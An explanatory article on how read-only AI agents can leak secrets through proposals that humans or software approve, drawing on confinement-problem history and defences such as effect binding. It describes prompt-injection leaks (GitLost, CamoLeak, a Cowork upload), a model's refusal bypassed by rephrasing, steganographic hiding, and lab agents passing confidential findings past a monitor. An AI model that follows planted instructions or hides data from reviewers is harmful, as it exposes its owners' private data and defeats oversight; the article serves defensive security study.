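# Can a read-only AI agent leak secrets through its approved proposals?

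## The problem: an agent that reads secrets and writes proposals

A read-only AI agent can read data but cannot change anything by itself. To act, it submits a proposal describing an action, such as a code change, a comment or a configuration edit, that takes effect only after approval. The approval gate is the person or program that accepts, edits or rejects proposals. Companies set agents up this way because language models make mistakes and sometimes follow instructions that strangers have planted in the text they read. The gate provides a chance to catch a bad action before it affects a live system.

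In a typical case, a company lets an agent read its source code, bug tracker and log of customer complaints. Overnight, the agent traces a complaint to a rounding error in the billing code and drafts a three-line fix with a paragraph of explanation. In the morning, a developer reads the draft, finds it sensible and merges it. The agent never had permission to change the code. The code-hosting company GitHub offers this arrangement as a product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which it sums up as "Read. Propose. Check. Apply." GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines an agent as an AI-powered process that runs in an untrusted context with read-only permissions. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, trusted software holds the agent's proposed writes in a buffer until the agent has finished, then checks them and sends those that pass to a separate job with the authority to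 apply them.

The developer in the example approved three lines of code and a paragraph of text, both from a system that had read the customer log. The paragraph might name the customer or quote a password that the agent found in a configuration file. The code could also leak information less visibly. If two fixes would have worked equally well, the agent's choice between them might depend on something in the log, and a person who knew what to look for could infer it from the merged code. Removing write access stops the agent from taking unauthorised actions, but secrets can still get out through the actions that people authorise.

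*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves two properties. *Write-authority confinement* means that running an agent leaves the state of the surrounding system unchanged. *Observation confinement* means that if two states of the world look the same in the data that the agent's role entitles it to see, then, all else equal, the agent's output is the same in both. Data the role can't see therefore cannot shape a proposal. Neither property gives any assurance about the data it can see, which includes the customer log.

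### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program, the service, on private data. Someone else wrote the service, owns it and charges for its use. A present-day example is a company that runs a rented tax program on its payroll. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the customer's data to its owner. Bad work produces wrong outputs, which the customer can use as evidence to claim a refund, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. The confinement problem, as Lampson called it, is to ensure that a program with confidential data cannot pass the data to anyone unauthorised.

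Ordinary access control doesn't help here, because the service needs the data to do its work. Lampson listed several ways the service could leak the data to its owner. If it has memory, it can store the data and hand them over the next time its owner calls it. It can write them to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. If the operating system prevents one program from writing a file while another reads it, the owner can learn something from whether a file is in use. The service can vary its load on the machine, which a second program running at the same time can detect as a slowdown. It can also hide data in its bill, because the owner must get a copy.

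He sorted these routes into three kinds of channel:

- A **storage channel** is a place maintained by the operating system, such as a file, that the service can write and an outsider can read.
- A **legitimate channel** is an output that the service is supposed to produce. The bill is his example.
- A **covert channel** is a path that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the load that a program puts on a machine.

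*20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (Millen) explains that specialists now use "covert channel" for storage channels and for timing channels, which convey information through when something happens. They call the misuse of a legitimate channel "information hiding", a category that includes steganography, the hiding of a message inside content that looks ordinary. The official American definition was broader. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) defines a covert channel as any communication channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Read plainly, that would include a doctored bill. Lampson's terms suit proposals better because they separate the output that a customer asked for from the side effects that nobody asked for.

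The most important part of Lampson's 1973 note for AI agents is the bill. Lampson estimated that suitable restrictions on the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an observer can tell N possible bills or proposals apart, each one sent carries at most log₂ N bits. A bill in whole dollars from $1 to $1,000 can take a thousand values, or about 10 bits, and a bill to the cent, up to $10,000, can take a million, or about 20 bits. Both are consistent with his estimate, but a free-text line for remarks would allow a far larger leak.

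How much damage ten or twenty bits can do depends on the secret and on how often the service sends a bill. Millen's example is a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in full in under nine minutes at one bit per second. He also took up the common question of whether anyone has exploited a covert channel outside a demonstration. He reports that Bob Morris, asked at a workshop whether any malicious party had tried, said yes.

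Lampson's remedies start by requiring that a confined program keep no memory between calls. **Total isolation**, in which the program also calls no other program, would then be enough. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information, and a program can hardly run without making any. **Transitivity** is a looser rule that lets a confined program call another only if that program is trusted or also confined. The customer cannot confine the operating system and so has to trust it. Its designers would have to list and block every possible channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

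**Masking** deals with the bill by requiring the caller, not the confined program, to determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Industrial purchasing already worked this way, though Lampson admitted that letting the customer write the bill sounds absurd. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum and sends a purchase order, and the vendor may turn the order down. For covert channels, masking also requires **enforcement**, in which the operating system makes the program's side effects match what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding disk accesses the program doesn't need. Where enforcement adds too much overhead, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may settle for **bounded capacity**, a limit on how many bits the covert channels can carry.

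Enforcement did turn out to use a lot of machine time. On Multics, an early time-sharing system, a programmer demonstrated a channel that ran through page faults, the moments when the machine has to fetch data from disk. According to Multicians, a website on the system's history, it was about as fast as electronic mail for short messages. Closing it would have required extra bookkeeping and disk reads. To close a related channel through processor demand, the scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for the more secret work and leave them idle whenever that work did not need them. Limiting a channel's capacity has lasted better as an approach, at least in written standards. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security catalogue under which an organisation should look for potential covert channels in its system and estimate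 their maximum bandwidth, though none of the catalogue's baselines (low, moderate or high) requires this.

### The proposal as the bill

Lampson's roles fit the agent fairly well. The company is the customer and the agent is the service. The proposal corresponds to the bill, since it is an output that has to leave the confined program for the arrangement to make sense. The observer corresponds to the service's owner. An observer is anyone not entitled to the secret who can see a proposal, its effects or its timing, such as an attacker, a contractor, or a member of the public who reads the company's open-source code.

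The comparison fails in one respect that makes the problem worse. A bill is a by-product of the service, so the customer loses nothing by shrinking it to a round number on a standard form. The agent's proposal is the product, and shrinking it in the same way would remove the fix for the billing code. Even a modest code change contains many visible choices that don't affect whether the code works, such as names, order and the wording of comments, and each of them adds to N.

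Masking, the only remedy that could reduce leakage through a legitimate channel to zero, fails for the same reason. It would require the customer to determine the proposal, the way a customer can work out a bill from a price list. A developer who could work out the correct three-line fix from a published specification would not need the agent. The approval gate does not provide masking either, even though a person reviews every proposal, because it reverses the roles in Lampson's purchase-order scheme, where the customer writes the document and the service may refuse it. Here the agent, as the service, writes the proposal and the customer may refuse it. The reviewer can reject a bad proposal but cannot control which of many acceptable proposals the agent puts forward, and that choice can carry hidden information.

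*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering the bill. If the billing routine is buried in a proprietary program that the customer cannot run or inspect, and she can check only whether the bill is roughly plausible, then she can no longer write the bill herself and masking no longer works. Her only remaining guarantee is that leakage cannot exceed the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. A busy reviewer, likewise, can usually establish only that someone else's code is roughly plausible. A company can regain some protection by fixing the form of proposals in advance, so that the agent only fills in blanks or picks from a menu, and then counting the bits of information a proposal can still carry.

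Schroeder de Witt's main point is that such a count may reassure people more than it should. If a program has no aims, it has no reason to prefer one fragment of the data over another, so a leak of one bit from a large file is probably harmless. But a strategic sender can pick the most damaging fact. If the agent has read the board papers, that fact may be whether a takeover is going ahead, and one bit is enough to reveal it. On this argument, a limit on bits limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of which fact to send, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most damaging fact. An ordinary limit may well meet the last condition for a secret spread over many bits, such as a customer database. For a yes-or-no secret, the limit has to be below one bit, which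 in practice means closing the channel.

This argument is conceptual, with no experiment of its own, and it relies on preliminary evidence that language models settle on the same conventions without discussing them. The step from bits to harm doesn't depend on that evidence when an outsider is instructing the agent, because the outsider can tell it which fact to leak.

### Error, injection and intent

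Which defences work depends heavily on who or what causes the leak. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and abuse legitimate ones. That is a sensible basis for building a sandbox, but it doesn't distinguish between three threats that need different defences: a model that makes mistakes, a model that an outsider steers, and a model that itself tries to leak secrets.

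Leaks caused by error are the best documented. In September 2026 the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, an investigation into more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had put on public GitHub pages. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, and some showed customers' billing records. No attacker was involved. Developers had asked their agents to show reviewers that a visual change worked. The agents worked from a command line and could not attach pictures to a private review, so they posted the pictures in public repositories and linked to them. When Glow's researchers reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory, the agent reasoned that reviewers had to see the images and that a private repository could not display them, so it created a public one.

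Creating a repository is a write, so an agent with read-only access could not have taken that route. But any agent whose proposals have a wider readership than its sources could make the same underlying mistake of serving the reviewer and forgetting who else is looking. Read-only access also doesn't prevent errors that begin with reading. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that, during a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read all the variables set on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. A model that leaks a password by mistake has no reason to disguise it, so a scanner or an attentive reviewer has a decent chance of spotting it.

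An outsider can steer a model through prompt injection, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) defines as an agent treating data it was only meant to read as an instruction to obey. The instruction might be in a web page or a bug report. Unlike with an error, somebody has chosen which secret to take and where it should appear, and is watching for it there. GitHub gives the example of an injected agent that searches a machine for credentials and encodes them in public issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) or comments. *GitLost* (Levi), from the security company Noma, describes how an outsider could get GitHub's workflow agents to reveal private data by posting an issue in a public repository. The attacker can also disguise the data by telling the agent how to present it. But the attack has to come in through something the agent reads, so defenders can try to stop it there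 as well as in the agent's output.

That second place disappears if the model itself is the source of the leak. The evidence for this is thinner and comes from the laboratory. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), language-model agents with fixed parameters wrote incident updates to one another over repeated rounds, and nobody had given them a code. Several pairings learned to pass on a confidential security finding, even though the sender had been told not to disclose it and a monitor read every message. The information travelled in the updates that the task required, and a receiver with experience of the sender could extract information that it missed without that experience.

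The finding held for several pairings, not all, and repeated exchanges between two agents favour a private convention more than a single pull request does. It still matters for approval gates, because a gate usually judges each proposal separately by its contents, while in these experiments the meaning of a message depended partly on the history between sender and receiver. A company that runs the same agent every night for a year gives that kind of history to anyone who can watch.

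### Where an observer can stand

A proposal leaks a secret only if someone who isn't entitled to the secret can observe the proposal, its effects or its timing. A developer who reads a customer's name in the agent's explanation, for example, may already have access to the customer log. Gligor's guide similarly leaves out channels that only system administrators could exploit, because administrators have to be trusted anyway and have easier ways of giving secrets away. So it helps to identify who could receive the secret before asking how many bits a proposal can carry. An observer can be in one of four positions.

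*The proposal text* includes the draft, its title and the explanation that goes with it. On a public project, anyone can read all of these, often before the reviewer does. This text can leak the most information, because free text has the largest number of distinguishable versions.

Some observers see only the applied change, such as the merged code, the new setting, or the behaviour of a product that runs on it. They don't see anything from the agent's explanation unless the reviewer carried it over, but the agent's choice between two working fixes can still pass information to them. A reviewer who rewrites a proposal before applying it may also destroy any information hidden in its wording, though nobody could be sure of that without knowing where to look.

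An observer who cannot read the proposals may still see when one arrives, how long the agent took to produce it, or that a night passed without one. A night without a proposal is a distinguishable outcome, so it counts towards N like any other. In Lampson's scheme, this timing is a covert channel, which the approval gate does not control because it checks content. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the abuse of legitimate channels among the threats it addresses but puts side-channel and covert-channel attacks out of scope.

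*The queue of rejected proposals.* A proposal can leak a secret even when the gate works as designed and rejects it. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a job in GitHub's workflows scans the agent's output for leaked secrets and other dangers, and if it finds any, the run fails and no change takes effect. By then, however, the output exists as a file. According to GitHub's *Artifacts*, the workflow uploads the agent's logs and proposed writes as part of the record of the run. GitHub's *Downloading workflow artifacts* says that anyone who is signed in and has read access to the repository can download such files, which GitHub keeps for 90 days by default. On a public repository, that means anyone with a GitHub account. A separate step strips recognisable credentials before the scan, so a plain password may be gone from the file, but a secret in a less recognisable form would remain.

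These positions matter only once the agent's direct routes for leaking data are blocked. Gligor argues that, in older systems, there is little point in studying how a program might leak a user's data covertly if it can release the data through ordinary requests. Similarly, an agent with an open internet connection doesn't need to hide secrets in a proposal. GitHub's design therefore puts a firewall around the agent and keeps credentials out of its reach before addressing the content of proposals. The proposal channel becomes worth studying because the other channels have been narrowed.

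Security researchers use two further ideas, labels and noninterference, to describe a closed channel. A label records who may read a piece of data or how far to trust it, and software can carry the label from what an agent reads to what it writes. Noninterference means that an observer would see the same thing whatever the secrets were. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits the concept to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer and praises it for stating only a policy, without committing to any mechanism.

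The overnight billing fix fails that standard. If the customer log had contained no complaint about rounding, there would have been no proposal, and an observer of the public code would have seen no change that morning. The fix is useful because it depends on private data. Rushby's report includes a diagram for such situations, in which secret information may reach a less secret level only through a trusted component called the downgrader. A deliberate, authorised release of information that depends on a secret is called declassification. The developer who merged the fix performed one, probably without thinking of it in those terms.

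## Images cleared for release: what a reviewer sees and what leaves

In the late 1970s the US military began building systems in which an officer controlled this kind of release. One of them, the ACCAT Guard, linked a database on a secret network to a database on a less secret one. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) describes the procedure. A query from the less secret side passed through the Guard to the secret database, which answered it. An operator or a program on the Guard sanitised the answer by removing whatever the other side was not entitled to see. The Guard then displayed the sanitised reply to a Security Watch Officer, who decided its new classification. The reply could go out if that classification was low enough for the receiving system, and otherwise it went back for more sanitising.

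The secret database was much like a read-only agent. It held the secrets, and a person had to approve anything it produced before it could reach the other side. Messages going up needed no review, but questions going down did, which makes sense because a question can reveal what the asker already knows.

In Walker's account, the designers also planned for the security kernel to control the officer's screen, so that neither database could show the officer one text and send another. A security kernel is the part of an operating system that checks every access to data, and its builders keep it small so that they can prove it correct. But Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, reports that the prototype ran on an unmodified version of Unix, without the kernel.

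A person had to be involved because the standard military model of the time let information flow only from less secret levels to more secret ones. Landwehr found that nearly all applications needed some function that broke this rule. The Army was testing a related system, the FORSCOM Guard, in which one operator screened the traffic of several terminals. Its software used some information about what users were likely to be doing to filter more accurately. Two other Guards, then being planned, were to have no operator.

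### A picture inside a picture

In *A Cautionary Note on Image Downgrading* (1992), C. Kurak and J. McHugh found that a program could easily hide extra information in a digital image, and that a person viewing the image on a good graphics workstation could not detect it. Anyone who knew how could extract the information after the image was released. They were concerned about Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job while secretly doing something else. Untrusted image-processing software might be one. They recommended against downgrading an image (moving it to a lower classification) based on how it looks if such a program might have contaminated it.

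*The image downgrading problem*, a page by Fabien Petitcolas on the information hiding homepage, uses two photographs to show how an image cleared for release can carry a secret. The reviewer sees an arctic hare, but the released file also contains a picture of an F-15 fighter that is supposed to stay top secret. The fighter picture occupies the lowest-order bits of the hare photograph's brightness values. On the usual scale of 256 levels, changing the lowest bit shifts a pixel's brightness by one level, which is too little for a person to see.

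The information hiding homepage gives the capacity of that lowest layer as 64 KB, or 524,288 bits. That is enough for 1,024 of the 512-bit keys in Millen's example, whereas Lampson hoped to limit the leak through a bill to tens of bits at most. A program can use more layers, but this does more damage to the visible picture. The homepage also credits K. Knox with a later refinement that improved the quality of both pictures.

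A reviewer approves a rendering, the image or text that a program draws on the screen from a file, but the system releases the file itself. Any information in the file that doesn't noticeably change the rendering gets past the reviewer, so looking harder would not have helped the officer.

Text has the same weakness. A developer reviewing a code change sees what the review page displays, but a text file can contain invisible characters and lines that run off the screen. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested how such text travels through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The protocol lets a tool's server send the user a question. They sent a message of 521 characters, 451 of them blank or invisible, and it reached the user's software unchanged. In another test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to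 a different account produced identical approval requests, and both went through after an "accept".

### Approving the exact effect

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design that closes much of this gap. Every consequential action has to pass through a gateway, which runs on a separate computer that the agent can't reach. One of their test cases is a leak in which a user asks an attacker-controlled agent to email a report to the boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes the email accurately except for the blind copy.

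The gateway starts by reducing the proposal to a canonical form, which is a single standard way of writing each action. In their notation, a proposal is a call q = (tool, args, ctx). These are the tool the agent wants to use, the arguments it wants to pass to the tool, and the context, such as the user, the session and the time. A function called Canon turns the call into an *effect descriptor*:

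Δ = Canon(q)

Canon writes file paths out in full, puts email addresses in lower case, and makes similar changes. The gateway rejects any argument that isn't on the tool's published list. Δ includes the blind copy, because it is one of the email tool's arguments, but never the agent's own explanation.

Next, the gateway displays the descriptor to the approver. *Trusted rendering* means that trusted code computes every element of the display from Δ, except for one region labelled as the agent's untrusted explanation. Different descriptors must also produce different displays, which rules out the two identical-looking payments. In this design, the approval card's title lists every recipient, including those on blind copy. The card shows invisible characters as visible codes and replaces a long run of blanks with a marker that gives the count.

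The gateway then ties the approval to what the card showed. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the descriptor:

h = H(JCS(Δ))

JCS is a standard that fixes how to write structured data as a string of bytes. H is SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit digest and for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. When the user approves, their phone signs a message that commits to the digest h. *Effect binding* means that an action Δ′ executes under an approval only if its digest equals the one in that approval and the user's signature covers it. An approval for one email therefore cannot authorize another. Each approval also expires and works only once.

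The gateway executes the descriptor it stored earlier. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the gateway refuses and runs nothing. The equivalent for documents would be to build the released file from what the reviewer saw, so that anything the display left out would not be released.

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions, so Kodathala and colleagues tested both kinds of display on 15 models from nine vendors. All 15 approved the email with the blind copy when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% with the description and 98% with the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the description. Most of those refusals happened because the test materials used placeholder text for the body of a message. Without them, the figure would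 have been about 2%.

In a separate test, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting something else. The approver was a simple program that compared the display with the user's task. The attack succeeded in 54% of 609 cases when the display was the agent's own description, and in 3% when it was the card. In that 3%, the policy allowed the action without asking anyone. With a simulated approver that believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card, and 5% of the time when the agent's explanation was removed. The 15 language models mostly relied on the trusted part of the card and were not misled by the explanation, but a pull request usually opens with the agent's explanation, and a hurried developer may read little else. None of these tests involved people, so they don't measure how often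 a human reviewer would notice the blind copy.

Current software often lacks even the binding. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the frameworks developers use to run agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which they could measure binding, it held fully in three and partly in one. In the other four, someone or something other than the approver could change the action after approval, for example by resuming a paused run with new arguments.

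Effect binding, however, would not have stopped the fighter hidden in the picture of the hare, because the officer would have approved exactly the file that left. The display would also meet the definition of trusted rendering, since a good monitor draws neighbouring brightness levels differently even if no person can tell them apart. Reduction to canonical form is the step that helps here. If trusted software discards the low-order bits, shows the officer the coarser picture and releases only that, it removes the fighter hidden in those bits, along with fine shading that an analyst might need.

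A canonical form protects against hidden data only to the extent that it removes differences the reviewer would not notice. For code, trusted software can impose a standard layout and strip invisible characters, but this leaves the wording and logic as the agent wrote them.

### When opening a proposal sends data

Displaying a proposal can leak a secret if the display fetches anything from outside. Many documents include a picture only as an address, and the reader's software downloads the image from there. The download sends a request to the server at that address, and the address can contain data. If the agent wrote the address and put a secret in it, the reviewer's software sends the secret as soon as it opens the proposal, before the reviewer can reject it.

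An address can hold a lot of data. Fifty characters from an alphabet of 64 can carry 300 bits. Even with a fixed list of permitted images, the agent can still leak data by choosing which one to include, up to four bits for a list of 16.

A similar flaw affected GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that attackers could use hidden prompts to take over the assistant's responses and leak private source code and secrets through the service that loads images. Press reports in October 2025 called the attack CamoLeak. Even if the user was allowed to see the code, the image requests carried it to someone who wasn't. GitHub fixed the flaw by disabling image rendering in Copilot Chat.

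A milder fix would be to load images only from approved servers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a similar restriction failed in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file in a user's folder contained instructions to upload other files from that folder to those servers, using a key for the attacker's account. The outgoing traffic filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a server means approving every function the agent can reach through it. A review screen can avoid the problem by showing addresses as plain text and fetching nothing.

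### How closely people look

An accurate display doesn't prevent leaks if the reviewer doesn't read it. SIGMA, a message system that the Navy and others tried out in the 1970s, asked users to confirm any action that could move information to the wrong place. Landwehr reports, without giving numbers, that most users confirmed every operation "without understanding or thinking about the implications".

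The best-known recent approval rate comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, but doesn't publish how many users or requests the figure covers. This doesn't prove carelessness, since perfectly attentive users would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. The stronger evidence is Anthropic's observation that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. These requests interrupted other work, and a developer probably gives a pull request more time, so the figure may not apply to code review.

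Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to watch for an agent going off course instead of checking each step. That may catch a bungled task, but it is much less likely to catch a secret in an otherwise fine change, because nothing goes visibly wrong.

One response is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it could work freely on the user's project but had no network access by default. This cut the number of approval requests by 84%. Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off with an approver who grows more lenient with every request. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees.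 Under that last policy, most of the successful attacks used actions that the system no longer asked about. The rate at which the approver tires is an assumption, and changing it changes which policy performs best.

Making requests less often doesn't help much if the agent can decide how often to make them. In the same simulations, an agent that kept trying to get a request through succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with a cap on requests and a lockout after several refusals. Without the limits, it always succeeded.

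People can also miss a visible instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, which they did. The prompt contained routine setup steps, with an instruction among them for the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When the company tried the same prompt 25 times, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The exercise involved only one employee and one email, but a reviewer reading a long proposal from a familiar agent has even less reason to be suspicious.

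A careful reviewer can still miss a secret that doesn't look like one. In July 2026, the Ghostcommit attack placed encoded secrets in a code change. A trusted display would show such data accurately, but the reviewer would still have to recognize that it wasn't ordinary data. If the data has no clear purpose in the code, the reviewer can at least ask what it is for.

### What accurate rendering leaves open

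Even if the display is perfect, the approval covers exactly what it shows, and the developer reads every line, the agent's choice between two working versions of the overnight billing fix can still carry a secret. The agent might normally correct the rounding inside the existing function, but move the calculation into a small helper function if a certain company appears in the customer log. Neither version contains invisible characters or unexplained data.

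The developer can judge whether the helper function is a sensible way to fix the bug. To detect the leak, she would need to know what the agent would have written if the log had been different, and no display of the proposal shows that. Similarly, the officer at the Guard could decide whether a list of ships was fit to release, but he couldn't tell from the list why the database had returned the ships in that order.

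Sorting the list would remove that choice, because the order of the ships doesn't matter to the person who asked. Trusted software can't settle the choice between two designs for a billing fix so easily, since a programmer may have good reasons to prefer either. The developer could ask the agent for its reasons, but the agent could give a plausible answer for whichever version it had chosen, and that answer would belong in the box marked untrusted on the approval card.

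## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost leak

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the approval gate can consist entirely of software checks, so an agent's comment can appear on a company's public page before anyone at the company has read it. GitHub (2026) moved the product into public preview on 11 June 2026 and suggested it for jobs such as sorting incoming issues, analysing failed builds and updating documentation. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bug reports and requests, and almost anyone can open one on a public project. Less than four weeks after the preview began, the security company Noma showed that a stranger's issue could lead an agent to publish a private file.

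### One run, from issue to comment

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer issues in one of its public repositories. A developer describes the job in plain English in a text file, with a block of settings at the top. A compiler turns the file into a script for GitHub Actions, the system that runs jobs when something happens in a repository. The compiler also rejects some dangerous settings. In strict mode, the default, it refuses to give the agent's job any write permissions.

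When an issue triggers the workflow, GitHub's software first cleans the text. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it disables mentions that would notify people, converts HTML tags into harmless text, removes links to untrusted sites, strips control characters and cuts anything over half a megabyte. These steps deal with text that could misdirect software, but an instruction in ordinary English passes through them because it looks like the rest of the issue.

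The agent then starts in an isolated container with a read-only token, a credential that determines which repositories it can read. It can search code and look up other issues. To post a comment, it calls a tool that has no connection to GitHub's servers. The tool checks that the request has the right structure and adds it as one structured line to a file of the agent's requested actions.

Once the agent has finished, a step removes recognisable credentials from the file, and a detection job passes the rest to a second AI agent. This second agent normally runs on the same AI engine as the first and is prompted to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. It returns only a pass or a fail. The workflow's author can add conventional security scanners to the detection job.

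If the file passes, another job applies the changes using a write token with narrow permissions. The job that posts comments can write to issues but can't change code. It validates each record, enforces the limits, sanitises the text again and only then posts the comment.

The limits cap the number of actions an agent can take. Older documentation from GitHub Next, the company's research group, lists a default of one comment per run, on the issue that triggered it, though an author can raise this limit. An agent that starts other workflows can also start only one by default, according to GitHub's FAQ. Such limits work well against spam but do much less against leaks, because they don't restrict how much information each comment contains. A single comment of 5,000 characters, chosen freely from an alphabet of 64, can carry 30,000 bits.

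### What the specification guarantees

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* states its central requirement as a formula. For every workflow,

permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅

The symbol ∩ means what two sets have in common, and ∅ is the empty set, so the agent's job holds none of the write permissions. The agent must also never be able to reach the credentials of the job that applies its requests at any point during the run. The two jobs may communicate only through stored files, which leave a record for auditors. Each request must be validated before any call that changes something on GitHub, and a request that breaks a rule fails outright.

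These guarantees all concern authority, and they would still hold if the agent copied a private file into every comment it wrote. The specification justifies separating the jobs by stating that "Compromising the agent yields read-only access". An attacker therefore needs further steps to gain write access, but one who only wants secrets can skip them.

The specification treats leaks as a threat, but it describes only leaks of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. It rates masking as highly effective for secrets that GitHub already knows about, and pattern scanning as only moderately effective, since new formats evade it. It lists the residual risk that "Novel secret formats, obfuscated credentials, or dynamically-generated tokens may evade detection". For that case, it recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible, changing credentials regularly and monitoring what happens.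 A plan to buy a competitor has no credential format, so a pattern scanner has nothing to match.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* puts attacks "exploiting side channels and covert channels" out of scope. For a read-only agent, this exclusion covers leaks through the timing of a comment, and probably also through whether a comment appears. It also covers a message disguised in the comment's wording under Gligor's definition of "covert channel", but not under Lampson's.

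### The leak

The GitLost attack, by Noma researcher Sasi Levi, did not depend on timing or disguise. Levi targeted a workflow that started whenever somebody assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body, could comment in reply, and had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

According to GitHub's page on its reading tools, an agent can by default read only the current repository and public ones. To let it read other private repositories, someone has to create a suitable token or app and add it to the workflow.

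The issue was in a public repository and looked like a follow-up from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. It listed routine items, including a request for the contents of some README files. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched one README from a public repository and one from a private repository, and put both into its reply. The workflow posted the reply on the public issue. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the issue had also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

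Noma owned all of the repositories, so no real company lost data, and the README of a test project has little value as a secret. The experiment showed that data could leak by this route. Because Levi tried several variations, it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. It also doesn't show how many organisations run a workflow with the same combination of permissions.

The comment had to get past several layers. Levi reports the outcome, and Noma tested the model's refusal directly. The other explanations below are inferences from GitHub's descriptions of the layers, and the one for the detection job assumes that the tested workflow ran that job.

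| Layer | What it does | Why the comment got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning of the issue | Removes risky links, tags and control characters | The request was in ordinary English |
| The model's own refusal | Declines suspicious requests | New phrasing made the request look like part of the task |
| Read-only token | Prevents changes | The agent only needed to read |
| Firewall | Blocks unapproved sites | The data left through GitHub |
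| Structure check and count limit | Reject malformed or excess requests | One well-formed comment was enough |
| Credential removal | Strips recognisable passwords and keys | A README need not contain any |
| Detection job | Looks for leaked secrets and malicious code | It could not look up whether the text came from a private file |

Most of these layers worked as their designers intended. The exception was the model's refusal, the layer best placed to detect that a stranger should not be asking for the file. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, the model behind the agent, refused the planted instruction when it stood alone, but complied when slightly different phrasing presented the same instruction as the continuation of a job already under way. Noma had bypassed another product's safeguards with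 a similar trick in April, so it would be unwise to treat a model's refusals as a security boundary.

The detection job examines the output, which contained the leaked paragraph, but it works from the buffered files and has no access to the live repositories. The paragraph introduced a software project, which is normal content for a comment on a software project. To flag it, the detection agent would have needed to know where it came from.

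### The same leak a year earlier

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs had found a similar leak through GitHub's official MCP server, which connects a user's own AI assistant to GitHub. They placed an issue in a public repository, and an assistant that read it revealed private information about its user. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison explained the leak as a case of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads text from people who may be hostile, and can send information out. Such an agent can leak anything it can read, because anyone whose text it reads can ask it to send the data wherever they choose.

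The assistant in that case could submit pull requests. GitHub's later product moved write access from the agent to a separate job. This prevents the agent from deleting a repository, but it doesn't break the trifecta, because the agent can still send data out without write access by making a proposal that other software will publish.

The advice hardly changed between the two leaks. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) told users to restrict an assistant to the repositories it needs and to be very careful about letting it review public issues. In 2026, Noma also recommended narrowing permissions, limiting what an agent may post in public, and keeping user-written text separate from the agent's instructions.

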